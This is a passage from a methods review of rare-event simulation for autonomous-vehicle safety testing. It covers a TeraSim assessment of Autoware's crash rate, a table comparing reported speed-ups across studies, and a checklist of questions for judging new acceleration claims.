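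*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* uses TeraSim to test Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, which has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles in Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers, tuned to those records, crashed 2.93 times per million miles. The paper reports an efficiency gain of "orders of magnitude".

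At Autoware's rate of one crash every 332 miles, however, ordinary Monte Carlo would need about 13,600 simulated miles to collect 41 crashes. A hundred processors, each simulating driving at 25 miles per hour in real time, would finish in under six hours. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 13.7 million miles. Acceleration is therefore essential for the safer car but only a convenience for Autoware, for which an ordinary run would also provide a quick check on the weighted estimate.

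### The main studies compared

The rows are ordered roughly from common failures to rare ones. When a study gives only the number of ordinary tests, the failure probability is calculated from the study's stopping rule.

| Study and event | Failures per million tests | What the speed-up compares | Reported speed-up | Agreement with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, cut-in conflicts | 7,000 | Miles | 2,770 (16 in tests) | Graphs settle at about the same level |
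| O'Kelly and colleagues, highway with lidar car | 12 to 1,900 | Dangerous events found | 2 to 20 | 12 to 19% lower at three of four thresholds |
| Feng and colleagues, cut-in accidents | 440 | Tests | 1,888 | Graphs agree |
| Feng and colleagues, missed highway exits | about 150 | Tests | 255 | Graphs agree |
| Norden and colleagues, OpenPilot | about 100 | Variance | about 100 with the flow | Reference had about 16 failures |
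| Zhao and colleagues, car-following conflicts | 38 | Tests | 328 | Graphs settle at about the same level |
| Zhao and colleagues, cut-in crashes | 6.7 | Miles | 11,700 (about 107 in tests) | Graphs settle at about the same level |
| Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2025), serious injuries in cut-ins | 6.6 | Tests, with a more precise reference | about 2,000 (at most 110 at equal spread) | 3.2 times too high |
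| Feng and colleagues, car-following accidents | about 5 | Tests | 375,000 | Graphs agree |
| Huang and colleagues, cut-in crashes | 0.74 | Tests | 7,000 | Baseline calculated, not run |
| Feng and colleagues (2021), highway crashes | 0.16 to 0.48 | Tests | 500 to 6,000 | Rates by crash type within target precision |
| Feng and colleagues (2023), two-lane highway crashes | 0.16 | Tests | 2,100 | Checked to about 16% |
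| Zhao and colleagues, car-following crashes | 0.095 | Tests | 112,000 | Graphs settle at about the same level |

### Questions to ask of a new claim

- **What does the ratio divide?** Miles, tests, computer hours, variance and failures found can give very different answers for the same experiment.
- **How often does the system fail under the traffic model?** Without γ, a reader can't separate the method's efficiency from the car's safety.
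- **How many tests did the whole job take?** The total should include the search, any training runs that used the tested software, and failed attempts at finding a proposal.
- **Did both methods reach the same precision?** If the ordinary run was far longer than it needed to be, the comparison flatters the faster method.
- **Did the team run the baseline, and how many failures did it contain?** A reference with 16 failures has an uncertainty of about 25%, so it can't confirm an estimate to within 10%.
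- **Did the team measure the speed-up on this system?** A figure from an earlier paper describes a different car, and possibly a different road.
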